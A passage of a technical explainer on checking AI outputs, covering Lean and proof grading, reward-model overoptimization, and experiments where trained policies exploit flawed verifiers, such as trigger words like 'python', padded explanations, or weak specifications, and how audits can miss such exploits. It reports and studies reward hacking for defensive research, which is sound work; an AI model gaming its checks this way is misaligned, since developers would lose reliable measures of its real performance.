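Requiring a proof to pass all 64 gradings reduces false positives but can cause many false negatives. If each grading has a 1% chance of reporting an imaginary fault in a correct proof, the proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time. Such a strict rule therefore needs reliable fault reports, which the meta-verifier is meant to encourage. Repeated grading also takes a lot of compute, with 4,096 gradings per problem in the first round alone.

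Competition proofs are also easier to grade than research papers because they are self-contained. Under the verifier's instructions, a proof that relies on a published result gets full marks only if it also proves that result. Almost no research paper would meet this requirement. A grader that accepted citations would have to rely on papers it hadn't checked.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them less than a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and that two related papers depended on it. A grader given only one of those two related papers could have missed the problem if it accepted the cited construction without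 checking it. In Lean, a theorem that builds on an unproved result must either state it as an assumption or include its proof.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Buzzard notes that the three withdrawn papers had none. This is consistent with what Lean guarantees but adds almost no evidence for it. All three withdrawals trace back to one error, which would have had about a 55% chance of being in a paper without code if it had occurred at random. The reason to trust the formalized results is how Lean's kernel works.

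The withdrawals don't give an error rate for the unformalized papers either. Three out of roughly 400 is less than 1%, but that counts only papers withdrawn by the next day. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some of them to repair proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

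The Lean code accompanying a paper also doesn't always verify the paper's main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release with accompanying code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive, and OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the full conjecture.

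### Whether the statement says what people meant

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the intended one. Buzzard's example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is harmless because it makes the statement false, so no proof of it will pass. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If the code accidentally required a to be both zero and positive, no numbers would qualify, and the theorem would be trivially true.

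The effort needed to check a statement depends little on the length of its proof. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes one line in Lean, and Alpöge used the version already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. Axiom Math's system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

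Experts can also disagree about what the right statement is, and the kernel can't settle that dispute. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked the Lean version of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof and agreed that it matches the existence part of a prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the problem's official description excludes this weaker kind of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties.

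Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution. Lean therefore verifies that the theorem is true but doesn't check the written proof. A model may repair a flaw in a written proof while translating it into Lean. A developer who used Lean's verdicts to train a grader of written proofs would then label some flawed proofs as correct.

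### Training a policy against a formal checker

If the policy can influence the statement, or the statement is too weak, the policy will learn to exploit this. Tan trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier automatically proves that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what the program must do. The share of programs that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models often satisfied weak specifications without solving the intended problem. After filtering out the vulnerable tasks, Tan trained a model that could revise its work using the verifier's feedback, and the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

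In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prevent the policy from changing the specification. They compare the submitted specification with the original and look for steps the policy assumed instead of proved. A program that passes only because of an altered specification scores between −1 and 0. An honest but incomplete attempt scores between 0 and 1, and a complete proof scores between 2 and 3.

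The incomplete attempts get partial credit without a learned grader. Dafny's verifier breaks a proof into many small claims, called obligations, and reports which ones failed. Ma and colleagues take a weighted average of the share proved in each category. Suppose the verifier proves one of a program's two obligations about its final result (weight 1) and all of its obligations about safe memory access (weight 0.5). The program's score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67. The researchers fix the number of obligations before the policy starts, so it can't raise its score by adding easy ones.

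On programs not used in training, this reward raised the share of fully verified solutions from 66.1% to 93.5%, while a pass/fail reward reached 71.0%. Policies trained with SWE-RM and CodeScaler may also have benefited from finer-grained scores than the tests gave, but in Ma and colleagues' experiment the extra detail came from the real checker. Their method requires a formal specification for every task, and checking a program against its specification can't show whether the specification is right.

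## What happens when a model is optimized against a learned checker

Unlike Dafny's verifier, a learned checker makes mistakes that matter more the harder a developer optimizes against its score. Several experiments have measured the damage by tracking both the learned score and the true score. Their results range from almost no harm to total collapse, and much of the difference depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the policy can learn.

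### How the true score rises and then falls

Tracking both scores takes a huge number of true verdicts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting most of them by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of the real check. Reward models predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

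To measure the amount of optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting policy. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows one of two curves:

- Best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a sets how fast the score improves at first, and b sets how fast the smaller model's errors reduce the gain. Both constants depend on the reward model and the optimization method. The starting policy's score is set to zero.

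For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the curve gives a score for every N. Here are the results for invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.15:

| Outputs sampled (N) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.40 |

The peak is at d = a / 2b = 2, or about 147 samples. Sixteen samples achieve 90% of the maximum gain. Going from 147 to 60,000 samples would take about 400 times as much computation and lose a third of the maximum gain.

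Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and in their experiments its peak was higher than that of best-of-N. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-N does for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both methods.

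Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold score. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Many developers add a penalty for KL divergence to stop the policy from drifting too far. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping the training early and didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

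*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in win rates.

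Random error can't easily explain why the gold score falls. Suppose a surrogate's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If quality has variance 1 and the noise has variance 3, each extra point of surrogate score adds a quarter point of quality on average, so more optimization improves the result slowly but never makes it worse. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as a feature that correlates with quality in ordinary outputs but not in extreme ones.

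The gold model was itself a neural network that read the same text as the smaller models. A test suite runs the code, so its results could differ from a surrogate's in other ways. The values of a and b from these experiments are therefore of very little use to a developer of coding agents, even if the curve has the same shape when the surrogate replaces a test suite.

### Choosing among thousands of programs

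In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) ran a similar test with real execution. Each task has a hidden target program made of four operations, drawn from a set of six: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, change the sign and square. The real check runs a candidate program on eight inputs and calculates the share of its outputs that match the target's.

The learned verifier is a ridge regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted features. Its features are the program's length and how often each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations appears. The researchers fitted it separately for each of 60 tasks, using 1,000 random programs with known scores.

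A single random program scored 0.079 on average. When the researchers chose the best of 2,048 programs by executing them all, the score rose to 0.831. When they chose with the learned verifier, the true score peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.104 at N = 2,048, although the verifier's own score kept rising. The next table gives the true score from learned selection as a share of the score from selection by execution:

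| Programs sampled (N) | Share of the score achieved by execution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 16 | 64% |
| 128 | 40% |
| 512 | 31% |
| 2,048 | 13% |

Like the versions of SWE-RM trained on little data, this formula is inaccurate on unusual outputs, which are more common in large samples. For example, if programs with one squaring tend to match the target well, the formula gives four squarings four times as much credit as one.

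In the experiment, as in practice, the verifier judges a program from its text, while the real check runs it. But the experiment's verifier uses counts of a program's operations, whereas SWE-RM and Dockerless use language models, which can represent far more about a program. Developers also rarely sample thousands of patches for one issue. On the other hand, this verifier had 1,000 labelled programs for every task, while a surrogate for coding agents has to judge patches for issues outside its training data.

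The collapse didn't recur in a larger version of the test, with ten operations and about 10 billion possible programs. With the simple verifier, the true score levelled off, at 0.191 for N = 256 and 0.184 for N = 4,096. With a stronger verifier, built from decision trees with 359 features, the true score kept rising and reached 0.357 at N = 4,096. That was only 59% of the score achieved with execution, down from 94% for small samples. A better verifier may therefore avoid the collapse but still waste much of the extra computation.

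Reddy and Karmakar also tested language models as judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to MBPP programming problems, and two models scored them without running the code. When Haiku judged its own solutions, the selected program achieved 84% of the score from execution at N = 2 but only 73% at N = 32. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the share fell from 86% to 82%, a change that could be due to chance. Half of the problems could not be used to compare the judges because all the solutions to each did equally well.

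The weaker judge, Haiku, made serious mistakes even on code that wasn't written to deceive it. On 13% of the useful problems, it gave a score of 0.8 or more to at least one ordinary solution that passed no more than a fifth of the tests. A model asked to write subtly wrong code wrote mostly correct code.

Reinforcement learning did more damage. In a single GRPO run, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP problems, using a simple reward model fitted once to 1,600 executed programs. Over 400 steps, the reward model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The score from real tests rose to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06, by which point the policy was writing useless answers of about 17 tokens. Refitting the reward model during training prevented most of this drop. SWE-World's failed run also ended in short, invalid solutions, but in the MBPP run real tests measured the drop.

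### Random errors slow training down

Now suppose that a verifier's errors are purely random, so that its TPR and FPR are the same for every kind of output. Correct outputs then earn J more than wrong ones on average. Subtracting the group mean leaves this difference unchanged, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ. In a large group:

average advantage of correct outputs − average advantage of wrong outputs = J / σ

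If q is the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts, then σ = √(q × (1 − q)). The table compares a perfect check with a verifier that has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2:

| Outputs that are correct | J / σ, perfect check | J / σ, noisy verifier | Signal that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.20 | 60% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.37 | 41% |

When half of the outputs are correct, the signal shrinks by a factor of exactly J = 0.6. It shrinks more on harder tasks because false positives also raise σ. J alone therefore gives the direction of training but only a rough idea of its speed.

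Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this result to predict the whole course of training. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong and η is the learning rate, the simplest version of their equation is:

change in p per step = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

When J is positive, p always falls, and with enough steps it approaches zero. When J is zero, p doesn't change systematically, and when J is negative, the policy gets steadily worse. Noise affects how long training takes but not the final result, which is what the paper's title refers to. The last two factors make progress slowest when nearly all outputs are wrong or nearly all are right.

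To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and randomly changed some of the test results. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, it solved:

| J | Correct programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |
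| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The two rows with J = 0.3 also fit the formula. At the starting success rate, J / σ is about 1.56 when the verifier only rejects correct programs and 0.68 when it only accepts wrong ones, so false negatives should slow training less than false positives.

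The claim about where training ends is less certain. The runs with J = 0.3 finished 5 to 6 points behind the run with perfect rewards, and 1,410 steps were too few to tell whether they would catch up. The near-total loss at J = −0.1 may also be partly due to the training software, which scored overlong answers as failures and could have pushed the effective J even lower.

### Errors that the policy can learn to use

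A learned verifier makes mistakes on particular kinds of output rather than at random, and a policy can learn to produce more of those kinds. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which are easy to check exactly. They added one deliberate error to the check at a time and trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With the exact check, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%.

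| Error in the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting symbol | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Collapse |

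The policies learned to avoid the false negatives. When the verifier rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both still had to solve the problem to earn a reward, so their arithmetic improved.

A false positive lets the policy earn the reward without solving the problem. When the verifier accepted answers that were close enough to the correct one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost no training signal.

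The two trigger words had different effects because each led the policy to a different style of answer. With "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and then mostly worked through the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote Python-like code that was never run and made up the result. The reward encouraged this habit, which produced wrong answers, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

J would not have predicted this collapse. If a trigger word appears in 5% of wrong answers, for instance, J starts at 0.95, which looks excellent. The verifier never rejects a correct answer, so its TPR stays at 1 and J can't become negative. Under the equation in *Rate or Fate?*, a rising false positive rate would slow progress but not cause a decline. The equation treats all wrong answers alike, whereas here the policy could move towards the wrong answers that earned a reward.

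A verifier with a lower initial error rate can even lead to worse training. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that it accepted, but training went worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided error taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

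The paper proposes a more useful measure, conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of outputs containing the trigger, calculated with the exact check. In tests with many three-token phrases, common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common triggers with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear before they did any harm. However, developers can only use the measure if they already know the trigger, in which case they could fix the verifier instead.

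### Leaky tests that did little harm

Systematic errors don't always lead to exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP tasks with two rewards, one from the original tests (about three per task) and one from an extended set (about 105 per task). The original tests are leaky, meaning they accept some wrong programs, and they accept the same ones every time.

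In five 400-step runs with each reward, the policies trained on the extended tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more of the new problems than those trained on the leaky tests. Zhang's upper bound for the gap is 0.75 points. The leaky tests made progress look better during training, with average rewards 8.37 points higher. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Continuing training to 800 steps showed no growth either.

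The policy did receive wrong rewards. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extended tests, so all of the positive advantage went to those programs. Only about half of the accepted programs that fail these tests are actually wrong, which limits the harm. Zhang also found that the untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. Training on leaky tests seems to have preserved these mistakes without teaching the policy to look for more.

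The most likely reason the policy exploited the word "python" but not the weak tests is that the trigger word worked on every problem, so what the policy learned on one problem helped it on the next. An incorrect program that passes three tests for one task is usually no help with another. The models were also small, and a more capable policy might find a general trick, such as writing code that handles only the kinds of input that tests usually contain.

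Surrogates are more like the trigger word in this respect, because one trained model judges every task. The verifier in *R2E-Gym* relied on the agent's confident comments, and CodeScaler gave high scores to some long, incorrect programs. A policy could exploit either weakness on any task.

Zhang's errors were also easy to locate in advance. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the later share of false positives among rewarded programs. Such a test can predict where wrong rewards will occur, but not how much damage they will do.

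### Seven flawed verifiers and one exact check

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) also tried to predict the damage. They built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's request to use a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can check them all and find which features determine each decision.

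The policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, writes a short explanation of a decision. The reward depends on which features it cites. A minimal reason is a set of features that is enough to fix the decision and has nothing to spare. Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to any minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of a single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The reward combines them, with deductions for excessive length or for naming the wrong decision:

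reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one case, three features explained the decision, and the policy cited those three along with five irrelevant ones. Its precision was 3/8 = 0.375 and its recall was 1, which gives a reward of 0.55.

The researchers then made seven flawed versions of this check, based on shortcuts that developers take. For each version, they calculated the selection error, which is the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations with different true rewards. Ties count as half. The selection error is similar to 1 minus the AUC, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

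They trained the policy for 150 steps with each verifier while the exact check scored every explanation in the background. The policy started with a true score of 0.731 on rules it had not trained on. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two separate runs:

| Verifier used as the reward | Selection error | Average bias | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
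| Sufficiency: are the cited features enough to fix the decision? | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only, without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only: does the text name the right decision? | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise: misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise: misreads 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise: misreads 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
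| Outdated: one rule is missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse: can't tell some similar features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier can't detect padding. An explanation that cites every feature always contains enough to determine the decision, so it gets a full score. In the first run, the policy learned to cite more features, with the average rising from 6.0 to 7.5, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The verifier scored the same explanations at 0.940. The explanations had fewer words than before, so a developer who watched only for growing length would have missed the problem. The recall-only verifier has the same weakness, and the policy exploited it in the same way.

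The policy learned almost nothing from the outcome-only verifier. Nearly every explanation gave the right decision, so whole groups of explanations received identical rewards, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

Random errors did more harm than the theory in *Rate or Fate?* would suggest. With ten features, misreading 15% of them affects about 80% of explanations, and both runs at this noise level ended below the starting score. The training method also mattered, since an earlier version that didn't limit the size of each update fell to 0.083 at the same noise level.

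The outdated and coarse verifiers did little harm because they still ranked most explanations correctly. The outdated one scored the policy trained against it far too low (0.619 in one run, when the true score was 0.875), but GRPO cancels errors that shift all scores by the same amount.

The language-model judge also did no measurable harm. The final score was 0.865, about the same as with the exact check. Before training, the judge had rated the policy's explanations at 0.884 on average when their true score was 0.731. The policy did not exploit this, though the researchers had informally expected it to. But the judge, Claude Haiku, had the easy task of listing the features that an explanation cited, and a fixed formula then computed the reward. The result comes from one run and is weak evidence about a judge that must decide whether a patch works.

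### Predicting the damage before training

Arunkumar and colleagues propose measuring the selection error and the average bias before training starts. They took 60 cases and wrote six kinds of explanation for each, including a faithful one, an incomplete one, one padded with every feature and one that cited only irrelevant features. They knew which features each explanation cited, so they could compare every verifier's score with the true score without training a policy.

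They then looked for a formula that connects these measurements to the damage, meaning how far the policy's final score falls below the average with the exact check:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that produce an update

The best value of β was 1.81 for verifiers that score explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that score them too low. In the first run with the sufficiency verifier, 54.7% of steps produced an update, so the formula predicts damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21. The actual damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only verifier, the formula predicts less than half of the actual damage.

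For the same selection error, an overgenerous verifier does more harm than an overly strict one, probably because it rewards bad behaviour that the policy can learn to repeat. An overly strict verifier mostly wastes some of the reward for good behaviour. The formula isn't a pure forecast, because the researchers fitted it after the runs had finished and a developer would need a short trial run to estimate the share of steps that produce an update.

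They then repeated the experiment with different software, a second model (Phi-3.5-mini) and several other changes. The sufficiency verifier caused damage in all ten new runs, and the damage was statistically clear in seven. But it was much smaller than before, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Generous verifiers again did more harm than strict ones for the same selection error. The two values of β fell to 0.565 and 0.175.

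The researchers tested several possible reasons for the difference, such as the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision, but none explained it. They found that a policy has to be good enough to exploit a verifier. When they gave Phi better initial training, the damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087. A developer can therefore use the test to compare verifiers, but not to predict how many points a policy will lose.

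Even the exact score can fail to show that a policy has learned to exploit its checker. When the researchers tested their policies on real access rules from public software projects, the one trained with the sufficiency verifier cited almost every feature and still got the highest average score, 0.779. The differences between policies were within the margin of error, but citing unnecessary features clearly lowered its score very little. The padding was apparent only from the separate figures for recall (0.965) and precision (0.702).

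The pre-training test also depends on which examples the developer thinks to include. It exposed the sufficiency verifier's flaw because one of the six kinds of explanation was padded with every feature, the same trick the policy later learned. A similar test of the arithmetic verifier would have missed its weakness to the word "python" unless some examples happened to contain it.

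## Measuring whether the surrogate still agrees with the real check

Any test of the surrogate made before training goes out of date, because the policy's outputs soon change. To learn whether the surrogate still works at step 200, a developer has to run the real check on some of the policy's outputs from step 200. A few hundred checks are enough to estimate what share of outputs really pass, but they can easily miss a rare exploit.

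### Why results on a fixed test set go out of date

Early in training, most of a policy's failed patches may crash. Later, the policy learns to avoid crashes, and the patches that still fail have subtle faults. A surrogate that recognizes crashes but misses subtle faults will then accept a larger share of the failed patches, even though the surrogate hasn't changed.

Gupta and Joshi cite results for a verifier that judges answers without a reference solution. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, so its false positive rate was 0.32 for the weaker model and 0.83 for the stronger. If its true positive rate was 0.8 for both, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was 0.48 for the weaker model and −0.03 for the stronger. These figures compare different models, not stages of one training run, and Gupta and Joshi list measuring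 a verifier's errors throughout a run as an open problem.

A surrogate's accuracy can decline quickly. In one surveyed training run, the reward depended on whether an answer matched the most common answer among the policy's attempts. This reward was accurate about 80% of the time at first but only 48% about 260 steps later, while the average reward kept rising.

A good result on stored outputs may not carry over to training, as the SWE-RM experiments with Verifiers A and B showed. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that language models used to verify maths answers are more accurate than hand-written rules on stored answers but easier for a policy to exploit.

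Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tracked such errors during training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of stronger models graded the same answers. Before training, a weak judge agreed with the panel on 76 to 82% of the requirements and a strong judge on 92%. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving until training ended. The panel can also be wrong, so this method is weaker than running a real check.

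### When a lower AUC comes from a better policy

A drop in agreement doesn't always mean that the verifier has got worse. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied tasks in which an output must meet two requirements, each scored by a separate verifier. In one task, a policy solves school maths problems, and an answer succeeds only if it is correct and appears in a box. Training raised the success rate from 30% to 65%, while the AUC of the verifier that checks for the box fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to chance. In another task, the policy designs engines. The success rate rose from 2.6% to 9.5%, while the AUC of the feasibility verifier fell from 0.80 to 0.51.

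The box verifier still worked. It ranked successful answers above unboxed ones 99.5% of the time, about the same as before. Its AUC fell because the researchers had calculated it against overall success, as a developer might who knows only the final outcome. If q is the share of failed answers that do have a box, then:

AUC = (1 − q) × AUC against unboxed failures + q × AUC against boxed failures

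A verifier that only checks for boxes can't tell a correct boxed answer from a wrong one, so its AUC against boxed failures is 0.5. Before training, 16% of the failed answers had a box, and afterwards 96% did. Even if the verifier detected every box correctly, its overall AUC would therefore have fallen from 0.92 (0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5) to 0.52 (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5).

SWE-RM and Dockerless predict the overall result, so they don't have this exact problem, but their AUC is also an average over different kinds of failure. If a policy stops submitting patches that crash, the AUC can fall because the remaining comparisons are harder. The surrogate is then less useful on the current outputs. An exploit can also lower the AUC, so a drop alone doesn't show whether the policy has found one. In another of Cieślak and Łubiński's tests, an optimizer found engine designs that the verifier rated as almost certainly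 feasible, but only 1.8% of them were feasible.

Retraining a verifier because of a misleading AUC can damage it. In a third task, the policy designs programs that process heart signals within limits on time and memory, and a verifier recognized violations of these limits perfectly. Cieślak and Łubiński retrained it on the improved policy's outputs, using overall success as the label. Its AUC for recognizing violations fell by 0.09 to 0.12 for a small neural network and by 0.43 to 0.48 for a verifier built from decision trees.

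Training on labels that recorded the violations themselves worked better, but the AUC still fell by 0.235 in one of four settings. The improved policy rarely broke the limits, so the new data contained few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of outputs from the original policy kept the AUC at 1.000 in every setting.

These verifiers were small, and Cieślak and Łubiński didn't test a retrained verifier in reinforcement learning. Developers can still easily follow their advice to sort audited failures by type, measure the verifier on each type, and keep old failures in the training data. Random audits of new outputs are inefficient for finding rare types. If 4% of failures lack a box, a developer has to check about 1,250 failures to find 50 that lack one.

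### Recovering the true pass rate

A surrogate's acceptance rate is a poor estimate of how many outputs really pass, because it includes false positives and leaves out false negatives:

share accepted = pass rate × TPR + (1 − pass rate) × FPR

If the developer knows the TPR and FPR, they can solve this for the pass rate:

pass rate = (share accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a surrogate has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and it accepts 32% of outputs, the pass rate on the real check is (0.32 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 20%, which is 12 points below the surrogate's acceptance rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula for language-model judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

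The correction divides by Youden's J, so it is unreliable for weak surrogates. An error of 1 point in the share accepted becomes an error of 1.7 points in the pass rate when J = 0.6, and 10 points when J = 0.1. Errors in the TPR and FPR also affect the result. In the example, an error of 1 point in the FPR shifts the pass rate by about 1.3 points, compared with 0.3 for the TPR, because most of the outputs are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for choosing how many correct and incorrect outputs to label.

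The formula can be badly wrong when a developer uses old error rates. Suppose the policy learns to produce failing outputs that look more correct, and the FPR rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while the TPR stays at 0.8 and the true pass rate stays at 20%. The surrogate now accepts 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% of outputs. With the old FPR, the formula gives (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 33%, so the pass rate appears to have risen by 13 points when it hasn't changed.

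A judge's error rates can differ this much between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a language model judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge's J was 0.382 for one model's answers and 0.094 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. Two checkpoints of one policy may be more alike than two separate models, but a developer can't know this without auditing outputs from both.

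### Combining many verdicts with a few audits

A developer with fresh random audits could ignore the surrogate and simply report the share of audited outputs that passed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to make such an estimate more precise by adding a model's predictions for the unaudited cases. For a pass rate, the estimate is:

pass rate among audited outputs + w × (share accepted among unaudited outputs − share accepted among audited outputs)

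The original method uses w = 1, which gives the same kind of correction as SureSim's for robot trials. For example, suppose 21% of the audited outputs pass the tests, and the surrogate accepts 34% of the audited outputs but 32% of the unaudited ones. The audited sample probably contains slightly too many good outputs, so the method lowers the estimate to 21 + (32 − 34) = 19%.

This correction can make the estimate less precise than the audits alone. Suppose the surrogate has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the true pass rate is 20%, and there are 400 random audits and 10,000 unaudited outputs. The audits alone give a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.020, and the plain correction raises it to 0.022. This happens because the surrogate disagrees with the tests on a fifth of all outputs, so the difference between verdict and test result has a variance of 0.186, compared with 0.160 for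 the test result itself.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by adjusting w to the quality of the predictions. With n audited and N unaudited outputs, the best value is:

w = covariance of test result and verdict / ((1 + n/N) × variance of verdict)

Here that is 0.096 / (1.04 × 0.2176) = 0.42, which reduces the standard error to 0.017. The next table adds a stronger surrogate for comparison. Its last column gives the number of audits that would be equally precise without any surrogate:

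| Surrogate | Audits alone | Plain correction | Tuned correction | Equivalent audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.80, FPR 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 537 |
| TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 1,350 |

The weaker surrogate's 10,000 verdicts are equivalent to only 137 extra audits. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would raise the equivalent total only from 537 audits to 544. The limit comes from the 0.51 correlation between its verdicts and the test results. So a surrogate with J = 0.6, which may be useful for choosing among patches, reduces the number of audits needed to measure the pass rate by only about a quarter.

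The tuned estimate can also be less precise than one from the audits alone, because the developer has to estimate w from the same audits. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that this can happen when there are few audits or the correlation is weak. If the correlation is zero, the tuned estimate is always less precise. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the number of audits. In the example, the weaker surrogate would reduce the number needed for a standard error of 0.020 from 400 to about 300.

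### Exploits too rare for a random audit

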